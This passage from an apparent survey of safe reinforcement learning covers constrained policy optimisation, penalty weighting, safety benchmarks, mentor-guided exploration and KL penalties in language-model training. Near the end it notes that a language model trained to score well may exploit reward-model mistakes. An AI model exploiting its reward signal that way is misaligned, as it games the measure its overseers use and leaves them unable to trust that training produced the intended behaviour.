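Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to neural networks. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much return will follow. Training repeats four steps:

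1. The actor takes an action, and the program records the reward r and the cost c.
2. The critic updates its estimate of future return, using r − λc as the reward.
3. The actor shifts towards actions that raise the critic's estimate.
4. The program compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts λ slightly.

The critic learns fastest and λ changes slowest, so the penalty barely changes between actor updates. The critic needs discounted costs, but step 4 uses the real constraint, which can take another form, such as an average over the episode.

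Tessler and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually settles on a policy that meets the limit. They assume that a policy meets the limit whenever small changes to it can no longer reduce the discounted cost. This is plausible for a limit on motor torque, since a robot that applies no torque always complies. The proof doesn't show that the final policy is the best one within the limit, and it doesn't rule out violations during training.

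They tested the algorithm on six simulated robots that had to keep their average torque below 25%. For comparison, they trained agents with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows the fixed weight that earned the most reward within the limit:

| Robot | Best fixed weight within the limit | Its torque and reward | Torque and reward with an adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
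| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker | 0 | 24.6%, 3,364 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7%, 866 | 26%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | None | – | 24.3%, 606 |
| Cheetah | 0.1 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No single fixed weight suited all six robots, and for the swimmer and the cheetah, the fixed weights that met the limit left almost no reward. However, the four fixed weights were far apart, so a weight between 0.00001 and 0.1 might have suited the cheetah well. The adjusted weight also left three robots slightly over the limit. The most awkward result was the walker's. It met the limit without a penalty, so the constraint should have made no difference, but the constrained agent earned less than a fifth as much reward.

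Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to keep the agent within its limit throughout training. At each update, their algorithm searches only policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. It recalculates the multiplier each time, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind changes in the agent's behaviour. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the algorithm reduces the cost without regard to the reward.

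Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update starts from a policy within the limit, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest change in policy allowed per update, and ε is the largest expected effect on cost, in any state, of taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If costs are at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.07.

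In the experiments, the algorithm stayed much closer to the limit than this bound suggests. A competing algorithm that gradually adjusted its penalty multiplier usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. When a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, around the 350th update, its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward. With fixed penalties, the four-legged robot's results were very sensitive to the penalty weight. A weight of 1 led to enormous costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

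Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin that closely resembles intrinsic fear. A learned model predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and this probability is added to the cost. Lipton and colleagues instead subtract a similar prediction from the reward. Adding the prediction to the cost affects the best policy only if the cost limit is binding.

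### A task that no fixed weighting can produce

At the critical penalty of 28, the delivery robot's two routes from the junction are equally good, and so is every mixture of them. No fixed penalty makes the robot prefer the one-in-five mixture that the limit requires.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same problem in a task with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀, the agent must move to R₁ or R₂. From either of those, it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much as possible in R₀. One solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, which gives each place a third of the time.

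Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R₀, the most it can, which leaves too little for the other two.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that place and stays there forever.
- If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to choose the right one.

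This is also a problem for algorithms that adjust the weights. The multipliers move towards 1, but the policy keeps jumping between extremes. Only the average over many periods is right, and stopping training at any moment leaves the agent with one of the extremes.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of location and multiplier values. After training, the program continues to update the multipliers, and the agent switches behaviour as they change. Each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. They prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its reward is close to the best possible. In a larger test, four regions needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, and all 100 runs met all four requirements.

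This works well for a patrol, but less well for a safety limit. A delivery robot with such a memory would take the stairs because it had recently avoided risk. Its owner may accept that if a fall would only dent the robot, but probably not if the robot could fall on someone.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that practitioners in all areas of deep learning should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Their main example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε.

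Since cos x falls and sin x rises as x increases, the solution is the x at which sin x reaches ε. For ε = 0.5, this gives x = π/6 and cos x = 0.87. If a penalty replaces the limit, so that the objective is to minimise cos x + c sin x, no weight c gives x = π/6. If c is less than 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is greater than 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0, well within the limit, but cos x is 1, its worst possible value. If c is exactly 1, the two endpoints tie.

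This happens because cos x + c sin x curves downwards, so its lowest points are at the ends. Even the theoretically correct multiplier, 0.58 here, doesn't help, because it makes π/6 the highest point.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that weights take a lot of work to tune. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used a multiplier that was adjusted during training instead, 15 of the same 20 values worked as its step size. They admit that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

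Their third argument is that constraints make designers more accountable. Anybody can check whether a robot falls on more than 1% of trips, and a designer who raises the limit to 2% has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty from 30 to 25 may have a much larger effect, but it looks like routine tuning. This argument seems right, and it applies to reinforcement learning too.

The cosine example, however, doesn't carry over to CMDPs, where a policy can choose actions at random. In the example, x has to be a single number because a neural network has one set of weights. If we could choose x = 0 or x = π/2 by tossing a coin, sin x would average 0.5, which meets the limit, and cos x would also average 0.5, much better than 0.87.

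*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Lagrangian dual of a CMDP has the same optimal value as the constrained problem itself. The proof uses the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each action in each state. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Some policy achieves any given weighted average of two policies' shares. The achievable combinations of return and cost therefore form a convex set, with no dents that maximizing a weighted sum of return and cost would miss.

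For some multiplier λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian therefore equals the best return within the limit. For the delivery robot, the Lagrangian at λ = 28 is 7.29 + 28 × 0.009 = 7.54 for both routes, the same as the return of the one-in-five mixture. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit. It still holds approximately with a flexible enough neural network.

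So a suitable weight always exists under these conditions, but several policies may tie for best under it, and some of them break the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example involves such a tie. The cosine problem differs because the right answer is not among the tied solutions.

The theorem can also fail if the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers an agent that plans for the worst probabilities in a given range. In its example, the maximum of the Lagrangian for every multiplier is higher than the best return possible within the limit, and the gap closes only when the range shrinks to a single value.

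Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties are fine for mere preferences, and that constrained training can be unstable. On their cosine problem, the simple multiplier update never settles. Training finds the solution only with damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total.

### What the designer still has to supply

A designer who uses a constraint doesn't have to set a penalty but must still define the harm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to state a safety constraint. All seven need a threshold and either a cost function or a list of unsafe states. This is about as much foreknowledge as intrinsic fear requires, since a detector that recognises accidents after they happen can supply the cost.

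A constraint can take much more work to write when the harm is less obvious. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a six-legged Sony robot to stand up using constraints alone, with no reward. The algorithm balanced the constraints automatically, and the robot stood up in simulation and in reality. Policies trained with five hand-designed rewards failed to reach the target pose in simulation. But the engineers still needed to know what a safe way of standing up looks like to write the five kinds of constraint, which included a limit of 2 radians per second on how fast a leg may swing and a tolerance of a thousandth of a radian on the final joint angles.

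*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents another option, a method that infers the constraint from an expert's behaviour. On a simulated navigation task, it earned 46% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. Two rival methods were about as safe, with costs 91% lower than that agent's, but earned only 14% and 20% of its reward. The new method replaces the cost function with demonstrations, which are also expert knowledge.

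### What an average allows

A limit on expected cost applies to the average across episodes. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a hazard, and the limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The robot could meet this limit by spending 25 steps in a hazard in every episode, or by avoiding hazards for 39 episodes and spending all of the 40th in one.

If a catastrophe ends the episode, the expected undiscounted cost is the probability of a catastrophe, so the designer can set the limit as low as they like. But with a low limit, the program has to measure very rare events. Suppose the limit is one fall per thousand trips, the robot is exactly at the limit, and the program updates λ after every hundred trips. About 90% of the updates will follow a hundred trips without a fall, so λ drifts down. When a fall does happen, the measured rate is ten times the limit, and λ jumps. Rare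 accidents make huge penalties noisy in the same way.

Stricter constraints require the agent to stay within the limit on every run, not just on average. Wachi and colleagues note that this is usually safer but earns less reward. The delivery robot, for example, would have to stay off the landing entirely. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims for this standard by setting the limit on expected cost to zero. An ordinary multiplier can then never fall, because no cost is below zero, so every violation, including those from early exploration, raises the penalty permanently. The convexity theorem no longer applies either, since no policy can have an expected cost below the limit.

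### Breaking the limit while learning

Wachi and colleagues also list which methods come with a proof of safety. Among 17 works on agents that learn by acting under a limit on expected cost, only one guarantees safety during training. Among the ten they list for strict limits at every step, nine guarantee it, including Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Such methods generally need a model, a safe starting point or some other knowledge of the system. The constraint methods that need the least foreknowledge therefore mostly learn to stay within the limit from their own violations during training.

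Researchers usually measure this on simulated robots. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), established the common tasks, such as reaching a goal without crossing hazards. *SGPC* (2026) reports results on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the customary limit of 25, and with tighter limits of 15 and 5.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and counted a final policy as safe if its average cost was below 25. For six of the methods, the table gives the share of tasks on which each was safe. A method wins a task if it earns the most reward among the safe methods.

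| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure (PPO) | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty (PPOCost) | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| Adjusted multiplier (PPOLag) | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Damped multiplier (PPOPID) | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| Penalty that grows after violations (P3O) | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| Small, cost-limited policy changes (FOCOPS) | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |

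The adjusted multiplier was much more reliable than the fixed penalty. On the easiest version of a task where the robot pushes a block, both methods earned a reward of about 27, but the cost was 151 with the fixed penalty and 18 with the multiplier. The comparison favours the multiplier somewhat, because Tomilin and colleagues used a fixed weight of 1 for every task. Where that weight was large enough, the fixed penalty sometimes did better. On the hardest version of a task where a walking robot must avoid stepping in hazards, the fixed penalty earned twice as much reward as the multiplier at a lower cost.

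The percentages also don't show how badly a method failed. All four of the damped multiplier's failures at the second level had costs below 27, while the fixed penalty's cost reached 333 on one task. A safe policy can also be useless. On the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk without using some of its feet, the adjusted multiplier kept the cost at 1.4 but earned no reward.

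As with Tessler and colleagues' walker, a constraint sometimes made a difference when it should not have. On the easiest version of a task where a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, the agent with no safety measure stayed within the limit and earned 5,230, while the agent with the adjusted multiplier earned 2,793.

Tomilin and colleagues also tracked violations during training for four of the constrained methods at the easiest level. On a task where a humanoid must keep to a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O, which won the most tasks overall, had the worst violations during training on seven of the eight tasks. On the speed task, its excess over the cost limit, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. On every task where either the damped or the ordinary multiplier exceeded the limit, the damped one exceeded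 it less.

Harder environments are still a problem for most constrained methods. In *CRAX*, agents that learned from camera images earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful from images. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports that many algorithms learned safe policies in a single room with a cost limit of 5. With two or three rooms, most earned either high reward at high cost or little reward at low cost. Only the paper's own method combined high reward with low cost.

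## Learning what is dangerous without causing it

With intrinsic fear, an agent learns what is dangerous from accidents, and with most constraint methods, it learns by breaking the constraints. An agent might instead learn from a person who judges imagined accidents, or from a mentor who already knows how to avoid real ones. If that worked, designers wouldn't need a penalty that distorts the whole task or a full list of dangers in advance.

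### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are meant to learn good behaviour in any environment a computer program could simulate. Such an agent's policy π can depend on its whole history h. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

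V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history gets longer. V*(h) is the best expected return still available after h, and V^π(h) is the expected return under the agent's own policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the values are scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever.

This standard is lenient in one respect, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. A delivery robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

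Even so, the standard forces an agent to keep trying everything. Suppose the delivery robot has crossed the landing ten times and decided that the corridor is better. We can describe a building that matches everything the robot has seen, but where the eleventh crossing leads to the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this strange building, so the definition covers it. A robot that never crossed again would fall short of the optimum there forever. The robot therefore has to make the eleventh crossing, and the same argument then applies to the twelfth.

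Cohen and colleagues prove that if a situation keeps recurring, an asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable course of action from it infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps. They assume that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent already receiving such reward would have no reason to explore. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents explore this thoroughly even without that assumption.

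If each crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.05, the robot survives n crossings with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is about 60% after ten crossings and 0.6% after a hundred, and approaches zero as the crossings continue. The theorem states that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, so the robot will eventually fall unless falling becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues say the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

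A person or an autopilot that can no longer reach anything dangerous must have lost a great deal of freedom, so "incapacitated" is a reasonable word for either. Cohen and colleagues admit that it doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. It also doesn't suit a delivery robot whose owner has walled off the stairs, although the theorem covers that case too.

### What the theorem means for the trade-off

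Adding a penalty doesn't avoid this result, because the argument works for any rewards within fixed limits. A robot that loses a thousand points per fall would still have to keep checking whether the next crossing leads to endless reward. A designer therefore can't rely on a penalty to keep an agent safe if the agent has no foreknowledge and must be asymptotically optimal.

The theorem gives much less support to Lipton and colleagues' claim that expert methods presume an unreasonable amount of foreknowledge. It shows that an agent in a dangerous environment needs some prior knowledge or a more modest goal, but not how much knowledge. For the delivery robot, the argument would fail if buildings where a crossing leads to endless reward were ruled out. The theorem also gives no timescale for the disaster and has no bearing on whether a penalty changes choices far from danger.

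An agent with a more modest goal can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it is worth trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes is 102/103. Another try would then lower the expected value to at most 0.455, so an agent that maximises expected reward never tries again. It may miss a large reward, but most people accept the same risk. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it.

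### Judging accidents that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have people judge behaviour that a program has made up. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. The agent collects experience, for example by acting at random. The program uses it to train a generative model, which predicts where episodes start and what happens after each action.
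2. The program uses this model to make up trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels.
3. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent uses the model to plan. It receives a fixed reward for each predicted label.

The program looks for four kinds of trajectory. The first kind makes the networks' predictions differ as much as possible, so a label will help show which predictions are right. The second has the highest predicted reward, which reveals behaviour to which the networks wrongly assign a high reward. The third has the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger. The fourth is as different as possible from earlier trajectories.

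Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional map with a goal and a trap. The agent started near the goal, in the lower left corner, during training, and in the upper right corner, with the trap in its way, during testing. ReQueST learned to classify 100% of the unsafe states as unsafe without visiting any of them, and the final agent never entered the trap. Two other methods used labels only for trajectories the agent had followed. Their agents rarely reached the trap in training, so the methods did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and the agents failed 75% of the time in the test.

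But the designers had already given the program a lot of help. They supplied the rule for movement, in which the next position is the current one plus the chosen velocity and some noise, so the program didn't have to learn it. Each query was a single jump from the starting point that didn't have to obey this rule, so the program could ask about any point on the map. The "person" was also a program that knew the right labels. Reddy and colleagues describe this task as a sanity check, in which unrestricted queries should succeed and realistic ones should fail. When the agent was tested from its training position, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

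They also tried a car-racing game, where the program learned its generative model from images. Unrestricted queries were incomprehensible there, so the program had to start each query from a real state and follow the model's predictions. ReQueST still beat the other methods. Removing the queries with the lowest predicted reward hurt the result most, because the car rarely left the road unless the program looked for cases where it did.

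With ReQueST, the designers don't have to list the dangers, but the generative model must be able to depict them. A model whose training data includes nothing like a stairwell can't produce an imagined fall for a person to label. The agent may also visit unsafe states while collecting data for the model. Reddy and colleagues reply that many later tasks can share one model, and that designers could train it on safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead of random behaviour.

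ReQueST learns which states are unsafe, but its designers still have to decide how heavily to penalize them. Reddy and colleagues set the reward to 1 for a good state and −10 for an unsafe one on the map, but to 10 and −1 in the racing game, so that the car wouldn't be too cautious. The labels supply the whole reward, so ReQueST doesn't alter an existing one, but badly chosen values can still misrepresent what the person wants.

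A later paper, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), tests ReQueST in three-dimensional environments with human feedback. The agent learned with about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically requires. The number could come close to zero if the people who supply the trajectories avoid danger, or if the designers record people doing tasks they would do anyway. People must be able to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states, but they don't have to define safe behaviour formally. The paper suggests that some tasks will need more accurate models, and it leaves real robots to future work.

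A model trained only on safe trajectories also has to extrapolate to predict what an accident looks like. This is probably easy for a car drifting off a road, but harder for a machine that fails in an unfamiliar way.

### Letting a mentor do the exploring

An agent that can't foresee a danger may have no way to learn about it safely by itself. Suppose a robot arrives in a building with two unmarked doors. One leads to the mail room and the other to a pit with no way out. In a second building, the doors are swapped. Any strategy for choosing a door without help fails in at least one of the buildings, but someone who knows the building can identify the safe door by answering one question.

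Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to such a person. Mentee starts with probabilities for different environments and for different ways the mentor might behave. The more it expects to learn from letting the mentor take over for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs.

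They prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor goes to zero, and that its expected return is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. If the agent kept handing over control with more than some fixed probability, it would gain an unlimited amount of information, which is impossible because its initial uncertainty was finite. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the reward it would get by acting as the mentor does, so it would change its own plan if that plan were getting less.

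In a grid of 100 squares, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps.

However, the guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position. If Mentee is already in a trap, it only has to match a mentor who is stuck there too. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe and that the agent could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

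They also compare this scheme with having a person block dangerous actions. Blocking interferes less with the agent, so they prefer it when the person can recognise every danger. But in a complex environment, a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent tried it. Mentee can benefit from the mentor's habits even when the mentor could not explain why they are safe.

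### Asking while the hypotheses disagree

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a stronger result for a simpler world, with a finite number of states and actions. Kosoy measures performance by regret, which is the best policy's expected return minus the agent's, both counted from the beginning. An agent that falls into a trap early therefore has permanently high regret.

The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take some optimal action with probability greater than ε. It can otherwise perform poorly. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves.

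The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from the choice. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

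The proof bounds the number of delegations by how much the agent has to learn. With N equally likely hypotheses, its initial uncertainty is log N. The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation reduces this uncertainty by at least roughly ηε on average. It can therefore delegate only about log N/(ηε) times, however long it runs.

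With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the more exact version of this argument allows about 60,000 delegations on average. The agent also has up to a 0.9% chance of dropping the true hypothesis, after which it could walk into a trap. Lowering η makes this mistake less likely but allows more delegations.

If the designer tunes the settings to the agent's time horizon (roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps), the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon. An agent with a horizon 10,000 times as long needs only about ten times as many delegations, and its regret per step is about ten times smaller. But with the same ten hypotheses and four actions, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds 32 million steps, even if the proof's unspecified constant is only 1.

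The designer no longer has to know which actions lead to traps, but somebody has to write a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and the advisor must never make a fatal mistake. Kosoy considers it easier to involve a person than to formally specify human knowledge, because much of that knowledge is intuitive. The list of hypotheses still requires some formal specification.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

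Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. At each step t, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is then the product

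μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

The central assumption is local generalisation, meaning that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor would take action m(x) in situation x, then

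| μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know.

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can have a regret close to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides a line of situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing which action is safe in one section gives no clue about the next.

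Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses the risky action on about 450,000 steps. Each risky action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is less than 1 in 50,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that isn't too flexible. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor questions at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answers. It uses these weights to choose a policy and propose an action, then looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks for help.

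García and Fernández used a similar rule for their helicopter. Plaut and colleagues prove a bound by multiplying the number of mistakes by the extra risk from each. The random questions limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's. When the two differ, the mentor has recommended the agent's action in a nearby state, so local generalisation limits the extra risk.

For example, with a million steps and situations that vary along one dimension, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 × L to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most about 0.01 × L, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent asks about 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps.

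An agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to reward. The agent acts in an MDP with possibly infinitely many states, where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both begin in the same state. If the agent gets permanently stuck in low-reward states while the mentor reaches high-reward ones and stays there, the agent's regret grows with every step.

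This regret is the sum of the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. A single wrong action can lose at most all the remaining reward, which is no more than T. So if an algorithm's total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, the same algorithm's regret in the MDP is at most (T + 1)R. Since R shrinks as T grows, the average regret per step goes to zero.

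If states have n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question then falls very slowly when n is large. Ignoring constants, it reaches 10% after 10,000 steps if n is 1 and after a million if n is 2, but only after 10²² steps if n is 10. This is because the agent has to cover the whole space with questions, and the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data, which would greatly reduce the number of questions.

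This agent needs no prior knowledge of the rewards or the transition probabilities, but it needs a very good measure of similarity, which is difficult to provide. For example, if an agent near the edge of a stairwell measures similarity by position alone, it will judge that a step forward that is safe two centimetres from the edge is also safe one centimetre from it. Plaut and colleagues give a medical example. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for any spot larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, a good representation would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as quite different. Somebody has to know about the threshold, or the representation has to capture it in some other way.

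They acknowledge that their method in effect requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The mentor also has to be safe, because the agent only learns to do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible return even with a mediocre advisor. In both schemes the agent has to ask before it acts, whereas Xie and colleagues' agent asks for help after it has entered an irreversible state.

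### Teaching fear with examples

Sanchez and colleagues use examples so that an agent doesn't have to visit deadly states. They tested their method in Sidewalk, a simulated environment where the agent navigates by camera and death ends the episode with no penalty. Before training, they recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached death and 38 in which it moved in other directions. A neural network with a memory learned to tell the two kinds apart.

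During training, the network compares the agent's last three observations with the stored examples. The agent loses reward if the observations resemble an approach to death closely enough, so this method changes the reward, as intrinsic fear does. The designer sets the threshold for resemblance, and a lower threshold penalizes the agent in more situations.

Episodes lasted at most 150 steps, and Sanchez and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs of 1,000 episodes each:

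| Agent | Average episode length in steps |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear learned from single images | 61 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 |

With the best threshold, the agent survived about 18% longer than one without fear, but it still died during training. An episode could end early only if the agent died or reached the goal, and the agents almost never reached the goal. Every agent in the table earned an average task reward of at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. The experiment is weak evidence that fear helps an agent complete a task, and it doesn't show that an agent can learn to avoid death without experiencing it.

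The agent that learned from single images did worst because it received a small penalty all the time, and dying early ended the penalties.

The designers didn't need a model of the environment or a good policy, but they had to know where the agent could die in order to record the approaches to those places. They also had to choose the threshold without knowing which features the network would associate with danger. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using fear conditioning in critical infrastructure, because an incorrect threshold could lead the agent to take unexpected risks.

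## Penalties and written rules in training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning can also change the reward or rely on what experts know. Here the state is a prompt, the action is an answer, and the policy gives a probability for each possible answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code.

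For language models, the catastrophes are answers that help someone do serious harm. A bad answer during training usually hurts nobody because nobody acts on it, so developers worry mainly about the final policy.

### Staying close to a reference model

Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained only to score well may learn to exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for a penalty on drifting away from a reference model, which is often the same model before reinforcement learning began. For each prompt, the objective is

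E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the answer, r(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model more often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in the source of the reward, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

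The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this by writing out the divergence between any policy π and π*:

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − E[r(y)]/β + KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Rearranged, the objective equals β[log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

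Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the good answer's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e = 0.272, while the bad answer's stays at 0.9. The good answer's probability is then 0.272/1.172 = 0.23. With β = 0.1, the good answer's weight is about 2,203 and its probability is 0.9996. With no penalty, the best policy would always give the good answer.

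By design, this penalty applies to every request, whether for a pancake recipe or a bomb recipe. In *ARMOR* (2026), a very strong penalty (β = 1) penalized every departure from the reference model uniformly. The penalty also never rules an answer out completely. Even with β = 0.1, the bad answer in the example keeps a probability of 0.0004, for the same reason that an entropy bonus leaves a robot with a small chance of an unsafe action.

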